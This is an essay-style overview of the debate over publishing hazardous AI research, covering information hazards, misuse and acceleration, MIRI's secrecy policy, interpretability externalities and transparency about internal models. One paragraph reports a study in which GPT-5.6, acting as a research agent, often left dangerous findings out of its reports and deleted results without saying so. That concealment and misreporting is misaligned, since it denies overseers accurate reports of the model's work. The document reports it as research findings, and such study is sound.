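# Should dangerous AI research be published? Information hazards and the argument that the knowledge is already available

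## What an information hazard is, and what there is to publish

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in 2011, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it when they ask whether a research result is too dangerous to publish. Biologists and computer security researchers faced the same question earlier. It became prominent in AI in February 2019, when the laboratory OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. Critics of withholding often make the availability argument, which is that those who could misuse a result already have it or could soon get it.

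### Bostrom's definition and the types of hazard

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways true information can cause harm. He left out false information because many of the harms it causes are obvious, such as people being hurt by a wrong claim about a drug's safety. He defined an information hazard as a risk, so information can qualify even if it never causes harm. In *What are information hazards*, the research group Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group prefers the term "potential information hazard" when people have no specific reason to expect harm and only want to keep the possibility in mind, because otherwise "information hazard" would apply to all of biology.

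Four of Bostrom's types come up repeatedly in arguments about AI research:

- A data hazard comes from specific, detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and news that somebody has built one helps anyone hoping to repeat the feat.
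- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a dangerous idea, including one already in print. If a country's experts talk mostly about defending against viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom's case is a bad role model, and he makes a similar point about a firm's way of organising its work, which a competitor might imitate.

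Discussing dangerous information can increase risk even when it is already public, because the discussion draws attention to it. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. He reasoned that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and that discussing the most potent ones shortens the search. Trying to conceal an idea can also draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom thought rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

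*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) adapts the scheme to machine learning by asking whom each hazard helps. It adds the product hazard, software that someone can use directly for harm, which helps people with little skill or only a passing wish to cause trouble. Data hazards, which the paper defines as models, training data or code, help people with some technical ability but no access to top researchers. Attention hazards help people who had not realised that a new technology suited their aims. The remedies can conflict. Researchers who say nothing in public about voice-cloning scams avoid giving criminals the idea, but telephone companies may do little about faked caller numbers until the public is worried.

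Some writers use "infohazard" more narrowly, for information that harms the person who learns it, such as a spoiler. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* defends that usage and proposes "exfohazard" for a secret that doesn't harm the person who knows it but endangers society if many people do. Bostrom's definition covers both kinds, and the dispute about AI research is almost entirely about harm to others.

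Calling a result an information hazard leaves open whether to publish it. Bostrom wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", because information may be so beneficial that society underinvests in it even after counting the hazards. He ended with two opposed policies, choosing more carefully which fields of knowledge to promote and committing firmly to free inquiry, and did not pick between them. He remarked that perhaps the strongest reason for a firm commitment to free inquiry would itself be an information hazard, the risk that scholars who allow themselves convenient exceptions will damage fragile norms of truth-seeking.

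### Misuse and acceleration

One worry about AI research is that people with bad aims will misuse it. Most AI research is dual use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. These uses are hard to separate because researchers tend to build general abilities. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of convincing machine dialogue, which can support people or manipulate them at scale.

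Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three stages between a new capability and lasting harm. Bad actors have to hear of it and believe in it, they have to turn it into something usable, and they have to gain enough from it to keep using it. Skilled people could generate fairly good pictures of imaginary faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do so without technical knowledge. Makers of fake accounts had often relied on photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could expose, and they could swap in the new pictures without changing anything else. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this widening of access an access ratchet because it is generally impossible to undo. A lack of harm so far is therefore weak evidence that a capability is safe, since harm may follow once somebody makes it easy to use.

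The other harm is that AI development outpaces the work of making it safe, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Bostrom's catalogue calls this a development hazard, in which progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences regardless of who is competing with whom. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a developer's capability frontier as the level of capability it has developed or deployed so far, and its safety range as the level it could develop or deploy safely. In this model, deployment is safe if and only if the safety range lies above the frontier, so a publication that raises the frontier by more than it raises the safety range reduces the safety margin. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before its successor arrives.

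Safety research can add to the problem when it also makes models more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls these by-product gains "capabilities externalities" and gives the example of making models more truthful. It recommends that safety researchers report such gains alongside their safety results.

It is unclear how much publishing speeds up the field. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), thought that a general rule forcing openness might even slow progress by reducing the profits from new ideas, and therefore investment, though he found it plausible that one laboratory's decision to share more would speed it up. He also expected faster progress to do good on balance in the short and medium term. He was concerned about the period around the arrival of advanced AI, when openness about code and science could make the race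 so close that no developer could win it while using a safety method that took extra time or reduced performance. The worry has since spread beyond theorists. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried...*, reported in September that some researchers think the industry is racing ahead while safety measures lag.

For misuse, the dangerous reader is a fraudster or saboteur, often an unskilled one, while for acceleration it is a competent laboratory with no ill intent. A way to train models at half the cost might be useless to the fraudster but very valuable to the laboratory.

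### The parts of a publication

Bostrom described openness in AI as a vector with several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and noted that even the most open laboratories could open up further, for instance by putting live microphones in their meetings. At least seven things are open to separate decisions:

- the fact that something works, which a team can announce in a sentence;
- the method, which a paper can explain in more or less detail;
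- the code, including training code, which defines the model's design and the procedure for training it, and data-processing code, which turns raw material into training data;
- the data;
- the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training and applies to turn an input into an output;
- evaluation results, meaning measurements of what the model can do;
- discoveries made with the model, such as a new molecule or a flaw in a program.

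People often call a model "open" without distinguishing which parts have been released. A model with open weights is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems whose developers also release the training data, training code and documentation. Withholding each component has its own drawback. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts the components into those that give access to the model, those that help outsiders analyse its risks and those that let them replicate it. These groups overlap. For example, a developer who withholds training data to prevent copying also withholds it from people who want to check the model for bias.

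Publishing evaluation results could cause both harms, even though they are only numbers about a model. According to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), results could demonstrate a new offensive technology, and a developer who learns from them that it is falling behind might sacrifice safety to catch up. But avoiding dangerous studies or withholding their results leaves a gap in the evidence, so the size of the risk remains uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who study AI and biological or chemical weapons often measure AI's help on harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, partly because doing or publishing the real study might breach security laws or weapons treaties.

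Now that AI systems carry out research, how to handle dangerous discoveries made by AI has become a practical question. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that systems able to generate new knowledge rapidly may bring dual-use risks into conflict with the norms of open science. The model itself may make the first decision about whether to disclose a finding. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told several models that each was an autonomous research agent with a verified finding, that it could send its organisation only one report, and that such reports often leaked to the military. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the episodes it deleted the result without disclosing the deletion. OpenAI's later Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything, and disclosed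 it when they did. The scenario was artificial and its warning about the military encouraged concealment, so the percentages don't show how often models conceal results in ordinary research.

The right decision about publishing can differ between parts of the same project. Suppose a university team trains a model to find security flaws in the software of infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into hospital patients' veins. The news that the model works would warn hospitals and manufacturers. It would also give attackers the idea, though they would learn little from it if others had already shown that this works on other kinds of software. The training method might cut the cost of training models of every sort, in which case someone worried about accelerating AI development would hesitate to publish it, while someone worried about misuse would not. If the training data consist of flaws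 that manufacturers repaired long ago, the team can publish them with little worry.

If the team published the weights, it could never recall them, and a person who knows little about security could use them to run the model against any pump. The training code alone would help only people with the money and skill to train the model again. Regulators can use an overall success rate from the evaluation results to judge how serious the problem is, but attackers can use a breakdown by manufacturer to decide where to start. The flaws that the model found are the most dangerous item on the day of discovery and close to harmless once every pump is fixed, so the question is mainly when to publish them.

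*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) made a similar division in a real case. The paper examines how vulnerable AI search is to manipulation through public posts, and it acknowledges that manipulators could repurpose its methods. It reports its measurements but says it will withhold the templates for generating content and other tools that would directly make misuse easier. One reason it gives for publishing is that companies already sell this kind of manipulation. It applies that reason to the measurements but not to the tools, although the same companies presumably have tools of their own.

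### The norm of openness and the Montréal Declaration

AI researchers have a strong presumption in favour of sharing their work. As evidence, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash against the closed-access journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the many leading conferences that were beginning to demand code and data. The usual reasons are that openness spreads the benefits of research widely and lets scientists build on one another's work. Publishing also serves researchers' own interests. Bostrom observed that they prefer employers who let them publish, partly because publications show future employers what they can do.

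In practice, AI researchers already published selectively. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that few always publish a system that others can run, and that many leave out details needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical and commercial reasons. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues (2018) also found that when AI researchers withheld results, it was usually for reasons such as intellectual property. They asked whether security might sometimes be a reason too, and wanted anyone who changed their practice for that reason to explain the change publicly.

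The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a set of ethical principles developed through deliberation among citizens, experts, officials and companies, includes principles on both sides of the disagreement. Under its principle of democratic participation, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". Under its principle of prudence, when misuse of an AI system endangers public health or safety and is highly probable, "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination to its algorithm".

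Whittlestone and Ovadya present the two as a direct conflict, but they quote the prudence clause without its last three words. The full clause covers only a system's algorithm, not all research about it, so a team could withhold the code and still publish its findings. The clause also requires that misuse be highly probable, so it would not cover a result with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and it does not mention acceleration. The conflict remains for those who count algorithms as research, as most computer scientists would. The declaration does not rank its principles and leaves readers to decide such cases according to the circumstances, except that it says public authorities should open the code of their decision-making algorithms to everyone unless its misuse carries a high risk of serious danger.

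*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes two views among researchers. Some want the field to hold back code and results when publishing them would empower bad actors. Others want it to publish such work actively, to raise awareness of the risks and support people building defences. A third position is to decide separately for each part of the work whether to release it immediately, later, only to selected people, or never.

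## The case for withholding dangerous results

Most people who favour withholding accept that openness serves the field well but want exceptions. How broad those exceptions should be depends largely on which harm worries them. Someone worried about misuse might hold back a few applied results, such as software that fakes nude photographs. Those who worry about speeding up AI development might also hold back basic insights into how AI systems work, even when they come from safety research.

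### Misuse

Publication is hard to reverse. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) gives the example of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. The developers stopped offering it shortly after its release, but people could still use it through various websites. An author who withholds a result can still publish it later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear.

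Hagendorff uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. Religions have forbidden some knowledge because of its nature, and scientists forgo some because they could gain it only through unethical experiments. His paper deals with knowledge that would do harm if it became public. What counts as forbidden varies with time and culture, so he doesn't think anyone can settle it permanently.

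A widely read paper will probably reach somebody who wants to misuse it. Hagendorff calls it a fundamental premise that there will always be people with malign motives who try to exploit whatever is technically possible, whether in companies, government agencies, universities or at home. If each reader independently has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing a result, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63% with 100,000 readers and close to 100% with a million.

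Whether one such reader is enough to justify withholding depends on how much harm one person can do. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to expect that amount to grow. AI systems are scalable, meaning that someone who can make a system do a task once can repeat it many more times by adding computing power or running copies. The paper's main example is spear phishing, fraud that uses messages tailored to a particular victim. Attackers used to need skilled labour for every target, but automation would let them reach far more people, including those whose language they don't speak.

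Authors also can't foresee everything that others will do with their work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop of specialists in drones, computer security and counterterrorism, among other fields, yet it warned that people would undoubtedly invent malicious uses that its 26 authors had not anticipated. This makes authors' assurances less comforting, but it also makes selective withholding harder, because authors can't hold back results they don't recognize as dangerous.

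Hagendorff avoids the problem by concentrating on easy cases. He writes that researchers regularly publish findings that anyone could expect people to abuse directly. He thinks restricting foundational research is misguided because most of it is dual use. He would consider limits only on narrow applied work, such as work on synthetic media, and he calls even those limits problematic because they undermine scientific freedom. One modest example of restraint he gives is Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. The researchers behind it released an outline of the algorithm but not the complete program, to protect the poker community and online poker companies.

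A harder case is the neural network that Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang trained to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They published because they thought withholding their findings could deprive people of the chance to protect themselves and policymakers of the chance to legislate. Hagendorff found their hope for a tolerant, well-educated society naive and urged more caution. All three agreed that the technique was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether publication would be more useful to the people at risk or to those who wished them harm.

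Authors who are asked to withhold a result often answer that someone else will publish it anyway. Hagendorff gives two replies. He cites studies that found moral behaviour to be contagious, and infers that others will imitate researchers who abstain. He also points out that big innovations aren't inevitable, so an author can say only that others have some chance of making the discovery. The second reply is stronger because it replaces a claim of certainty with a probability that people can try to estimate. The first would need evidence that restraint spreads among competing laboratories in particular.

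His own estimate of what withholding research achieves is generous. He assumes that numerous harms, such as election rigging, could not have happened if psychologists had not published their methods for inferring personality from people's digital traces, but firms that sell political persuasion have a strong incentive to do that research themselves.

The argument doesn't require perfect secrecy. After face-swapped pornography spread on Reddit in late 2017, Reddit and other sites cracked down on discussion of the technique. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* judged that the crackdown hadn't fully succeeded but had probably slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less sophisticated users. It conceded that limiting the spread of an AI development would probably be difficult, since people reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. It also warned researchers not to cite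 the risk of misuse as an excuse for unnecessary secrecy, for instance when their real motive is to stay ahead of competitors. It left open whether AI research was yet dangerous enough to justify pre-publication risk assessments, which it described as normal in biotechnology and computer security.

### MIRI and research that is secret by default

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* dealt only with deliberate misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worried mainly about harm without malice. It considered smarter-than-human AI a likely cause of existential catastrophe. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI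 research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction so far to worries about dangerous research.

MIRI wanted to clear up basic confusions about concepts such as optimisation, so that people could think about them without accidentally talking nonsense. Nate Soares, then its executive director, argued for delaying the release of such insights, potentially for a very long time, because he saw no reliable way to predict whether they would also help people build more powerful AI, and finding out could take years. He illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error could be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. Probability theory can't sort pictures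 of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but he was much less sure that spreading them would do good if they were like probability theory.

MIRI also had reasons other than danger for withholding results. Its researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares also wanted to avoid spending time explaining half-formed ideas to people who had shown little interest in them. He observed that Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism and James Clerk Maxwell later put their content into a few equations, so most scientists could safely wait for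 the equations.

Soares himself said that a start-up might keep its work private for the same reasons of focus. These reasons would hold even if none of the results were dangerous. They rest on the impressions of MIRI's own staff, who had no comparable group working in public to measure their progress against.

MIRI called the costs of its policy substantial. It expected more difficulty attracting and judging recruits, getting useful criticism from outsiders and persuading donors that its work deserved support. Researchers elsewhere would lose insights that could have sped up their own work, and the longer MIRI waited to publish, the more likely it was that someone else would spend time rediscovering the same thing. MIRI still expected the policy to speed up its own research considerably on balance. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only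 because it "generates data for the community" about its consequences.

### Should safety researchers publish?

The dispute later spread to interpretability, research that looks inside a trained model to work out how it produces its outputs. Many safety researchers hope to use it to detect deception or hidden goals. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, written in 2023, Soares supported the field but said researchers should keep their work closed insofar as it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He suggested they could still share it with people committed not to use it that way. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to producing such advances and that it was important to grow the field, which would be harder under secrecy. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to make a strategic difference, it would produce serious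 capability improvements first. He thought it much more important to stop publishing direct capabilities research.

Some researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think almost every insight about AI is hazardous to publish. Far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into aligning it, so most people who can use a new idea will use it to build. These researchers also argue that alignment is harder than building powerful AI and needs more time for steps that must happen in sequence. MIRI made a similar point in 2018, writing that people could clear up some confusions only after others. If a problem takes ten successive breakthroughs at a year each, hiring more researchers won't solve it in five years, but faster capabilities research can reduce the time available to solve it.

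Proponents of withholding argue that an author should ask whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and that even a small net boost to capabilities counts against publishing. They also argue that an author isn't excused because the idea is already public, since drawing capabilities researchers' attention to a neglected idea still creates an attention hazard.

One reply starts from the assumption that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and are equally productive. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, work in that field would grow by only a tenth, so the accidental contribution from their safety papers should be much smaller. If withholding results halved the speed of safety research, it would therefore slow safety far more than capabilities.

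The calculation assumes that no single idea matters much more than the rest. People who doubt this often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI used it to turn systems that only continued a text into a generally useful product. People disagree about how much it accelerated the field.

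The point about sequential time is a better objection to the arithmetic, since doubling the amount of safety research may not halve the time it takes. But it doesn't clearly favour secrecy. If each breakthrough depends on the one before, the people who could make the next one need to know about the last. Secrecy could delay each step in safety research, and slower progress in capabilities might not make up for the lost time.

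Capabilities researchers may also ignore most of what safety researchers write. They see more ideas than they can try, and they don't know which ones work. A speculative essay about a better training method is therefore less hazardous than a short paper with experiments showing an improvement. A safety researcher who tests whether an idea makes models more capable has started doing capabilities research, and has reason to think again before publishing the results.

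### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Until 2022 the worry that interpretability would advance capabilities was mostly theoretical. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* cites a paper from that December as a real example. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to improve an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models.

A transformer uses attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead updates a running summary as it reads, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. However, such models had lagged behind transformers at language.

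To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tests that earlier interpretability research had linked to how transformers learn from the text in front of them. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. In the first test, a model reads a string of letters and must recall which one followed a special marker. In the second, it reads pairs of letters and numbers and must give the number paired with a particular letter. All the models had two layers.

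| Model | Recall after a marker (%) | Recall of a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an existing state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare tokens across the text. Interpretability research provided the tests that led to much of this diagnosis. They designed the H3 layer to add both abilities. One part of it stores recent tokens, another keeps selected information for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs by the current input lets the layer compare the two. According to the paper, the layer was "loosely inspired by linear attention", an existing variant of attention that needs less computation. The paper also made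 state space models run faster by arranging their calculations to suit the hardware, but this work was unrelated to induction heads.

The design worked fairly well. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million parameters on text from the web and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. H3 reached 21.0, against 24.0 for the better of the two older state space models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6, beating the transformer. But the older Gated State Spaces model, which had failed the recall tests, reached 19.8 with two attention layers added, so most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer did not require the new layer. They later trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which also had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size.

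*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* notes that a later design called Hyena built on H3, and that the Hyena paper credited research on the inner workings of transformers for inspiration. A year after H3, *Zoology* (2023), a paper on recall in efficient language models, cited both designs along with the induction-heads research. The case study's author doubted that this kind of architecture would become the state of the art, or that the two papers would bring advanced AI much closer, though this was an early guess. Even if a descendant of H3 did very well, interpretability would deserve only part of the credit, since it contributed tests and a diagnosis to a design that drew mainly on other work.

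One reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said that people had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. It cautioned that this record is weak evidence, because so few new ideas in machine learning last, and that one lasting success could have a very large effect.

### Weighing one result at a time

Under a proposal that circulated among alignment researchers in 2023, researchers would decide how widely to share each interpretability result case by case, instead of following a general rule. They would compare how readily the result advances alignment with how readily it advances capabilities. They would publish it widely if its potential for capabilities is low, and start with a small trusted circle if it is high. For example, neural networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons,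 which is called superposition. A technique for separating the concepts would probably advance capabilities less than a fundamental insight into how transformers store them.

The proposal also warns against relying on a good track record. Interpretability tools probably become more useful for alignment and capabilities at the same time, because both uses depend on how much the tools reveal. If so, the lack of harm so far may only mean that the tools are weak. A few publications will probably account for most of the effect, so a team that has safely published five minor papers has learned little about whether to publish a major one.

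But authors can compare the two effects only if they can predict them, which MIRI thought very difficult. A reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* suggests that choosing narrower research would make prediction easier. It argues that researchers who try to understand everything about a model will collect whatever is easiest to find, which mostly helps capabilities, while those who study only a model's values can expect their findings to help mainly with alignment. Another participant answered that broad research can uncover problems nobody knew to look for.

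How much is lost through secrecy depends partly on what one expects interpretability research to produce. If the field advances through a few deep insights, a small closed group might do well. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argued that it will consist largely of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. He would accept capabilities arriving six months early in exchange for a world in which developers routinely look inside their models. He offered no measurements to support that trade-off, but if tools improve the way he describes, keeping them secret would probably slow their improvement.

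Openness also attracts researchers. Those at universities need publications, and some who would otherwise work on capabilities might move to interpretability if it were a thriving academic field. Critics of publishing reply that these researchers will be drawn to whatever work improves models. But a researcher who moves from building more capable models to explaining them probably poses less risk than before.

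### What became of MIRI's closed research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans while supporting some research on a smaller scale. At the start of 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

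This is weak evidence against secrecy. MIRI was attempting something very difficult, and it judged that the rest of the field, which mostly published its work, had also made far too little progress. Nobody ran the same programme in public for comparison. MIRI also wanted a broad audience for its arguments about the danger of AI, which it could make without releasing technical results, so its change of strategy did not amount to a new belief in open research.

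The outcome counts against MIRI's prediction that closed research would progress considerably faster, or at least shows that any gain in speed was not enough. Lack of criticism and difficulty in recruiting, two of the drawbacks MIRI had listed in 2018, could plausibly have contributed to the failure. Outsiders had little chance of finding out whether they did, because MIRI had said it would not share the technical details any time soon. They also couldn't judge whether the ideas would have helped anyone build more powerful AI. If MIRI had published, other researchers could at least have seen which approaches it tried and where they failed.

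## The case for open publication, and whether openness helps defenders

Outsiders could only guess where MIRI's closed research had gone wrong. People who favour open publication expect the same problem wherever laboratories keep results to themselves. They warn that errors will go unnoticed, small institutions won't be able to take part, and a few companies will hold power that nobody else can check. Many also claim that publishing reduces misuse because it helps defenders more than attackers. That claim comes largely from computer security, where it is often true, but it is less reliable in AI.

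### Outside scrutiny

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected mainly to how it had done so. OpenAI had published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the training code or the full dataset. It had also let a few journalists try the full model in advance, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. EFF complained that OpenAI had backed its warning with only a bullet-point list of risks. Other researchers couldn't measure how capable the model was or look for ways to reduce the dangers.

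EFF also worried that withholding research would weaken the field's norm of openness. Private laboratories did a large share of the leading research because much of it needed so much computing power and data, and they already had commercial reasons to keep their code and data to themselves. The norm gave them a social reason to publish. If a respected laboratory broke that norm, others might decide that withholding was acceptable, and EFF feared an arms race between corporate giants. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did have models well beyond any they had released, but the commercial reasons EFF listed could explain this even if the decision to withhold GPT-2 had no influence.

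Openness matters most to researchers who can't afford to train large models themselves. EFF pointed out that Google had released its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and that BERT had already led to a great deal of further research. EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full GPT-2, but left open whether OpenAI had been right to withhold the model from everyone else.

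*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes another way to include such researchers. Any laboratory that released a leading model would also have to publish a small model distilled from it (trained to imitate it), with the same data and objectives. Outsiders could test safety methods on the small model, and the laboratory could apply what they learned to the large one. This works only to the extent that the two models behave alike. If the small model lacks the abilities that make the large one dangerous, it is safer to publish, but researchers can learn less about the danger from it.

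### Short-run and long-run effects

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* viewed openness favourably in the short run but found its long-run effects harder to judge, partly because the answer depends on whose welfare counts. People alive today could gain much from advanced AI if it arrives in their lifetimes, so they have reason to want it soon. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would worry much more about whether AI arrives safely than about whether it arrives a decade earlier.

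Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was plausibly good on either view. He was more doubtful about openness in code, science and possibly capabilities because he worried about a close race. A laboratory with a year's lead could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first, but not if openness had cut its lead to three months.

Narrowing the lead also makes it harder for one group to monopolise advanced AI. A reader who fears a monopoly more than a careless race could therefore accept Bostrom's analysis and still favour publishing code. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* cites Bostrom on another benefit of openness, that it lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on. Outsiders need this information to hold the laboratories to account.

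### Models that the public can't see

Much of the recent argument for openness concerns models that companies use but haven't released. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI governance researcher Charlotte Stix warned that such development is a serious threat to society. The evaluation nonprofit METR had already argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a company's internal use of a model could itself pose unacceptable risks, so transparency shouldn't wait for a release. METR accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and didn't ask laboratories to share everything. It wanted them to protect whistleblowers and publish their policies for disclosing dangerous capabilities and for deciding when to scale up. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About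 Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues still found that outsiders had limited oversight of the models that companies were using to automate AI research.

METR's review of Anthropic in November 2026 is good evidence that the public lacked information about the pace of AI progress. METR spent 11 weeks investigating, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, an explanation that the internal models ruled out.

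Publishing models doesn't guarantee that people will notice what the models can do. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that people can't prepare for progress they don't appreciate, and that many missed that year's biggest advances because these were in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, couldn't readily use.

METR's report also shows what a laboratory might fear from openness. Anthropic redacted much of it, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drove the speedup would be commercially harmful and might give others a roadmap for going faster. OpenAI then published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Mowshowitz's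 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that competitors would get a clearer picture of the company's position but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The two decisions are compatible because a measurement shows the public how fast a laboratory is moving without giving rivals much help in catching up, whereas an explanation of the causes could help them a lot.

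Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the best model. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier AI research and had said it would sabotage others who tried. He expected this to widen the gap in power. Howard wanted to open up this kind of research, but other critics of concentrated power want oversight. Bengio, who raised the same concern about Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, called for a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (Fortune, 2026).

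History offers some support for disclosing dangerous research to at least a government. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, notes that the builders of the first atomic bomb kept Congress mostly in the dark, and argues that keeping secrets from a legislature should require an extremely strong justification. A draft report for California drew a similar lesson from the tobacco and energy industries, whose companies had better access to evidence of harm than the public did. According to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*, it concluded that outside risk assessments could have given decision-makers the evidence they lacked. These examples support disclosure more than open publication, because legislators and inspectors can receive such information without anyone publishing it.

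### A ban on using secret models for research

In *If it's not safe for the public*, published in November 2026, Jacob Brinton proposed that laboratories be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. To estimate how far ahead internal models were, he used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The average was 5.4 points when he accounted for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable.

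The estimate covers only one company. It may also be too low, because METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and a smaller team could have started using it earlier.

In December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a similar rule in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that a laboratory wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel wanted the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. Laboratories could still take time to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. Patel expected the gap to widen without such a rule, because preparing a model for the public takes work on safeguards, legal questions and user interfaces, which slows a laboratory that mainly wants to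 build the next model.

One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies held this view. Patel replied that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is used to build its successor. Anthropic partly agreed. It told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

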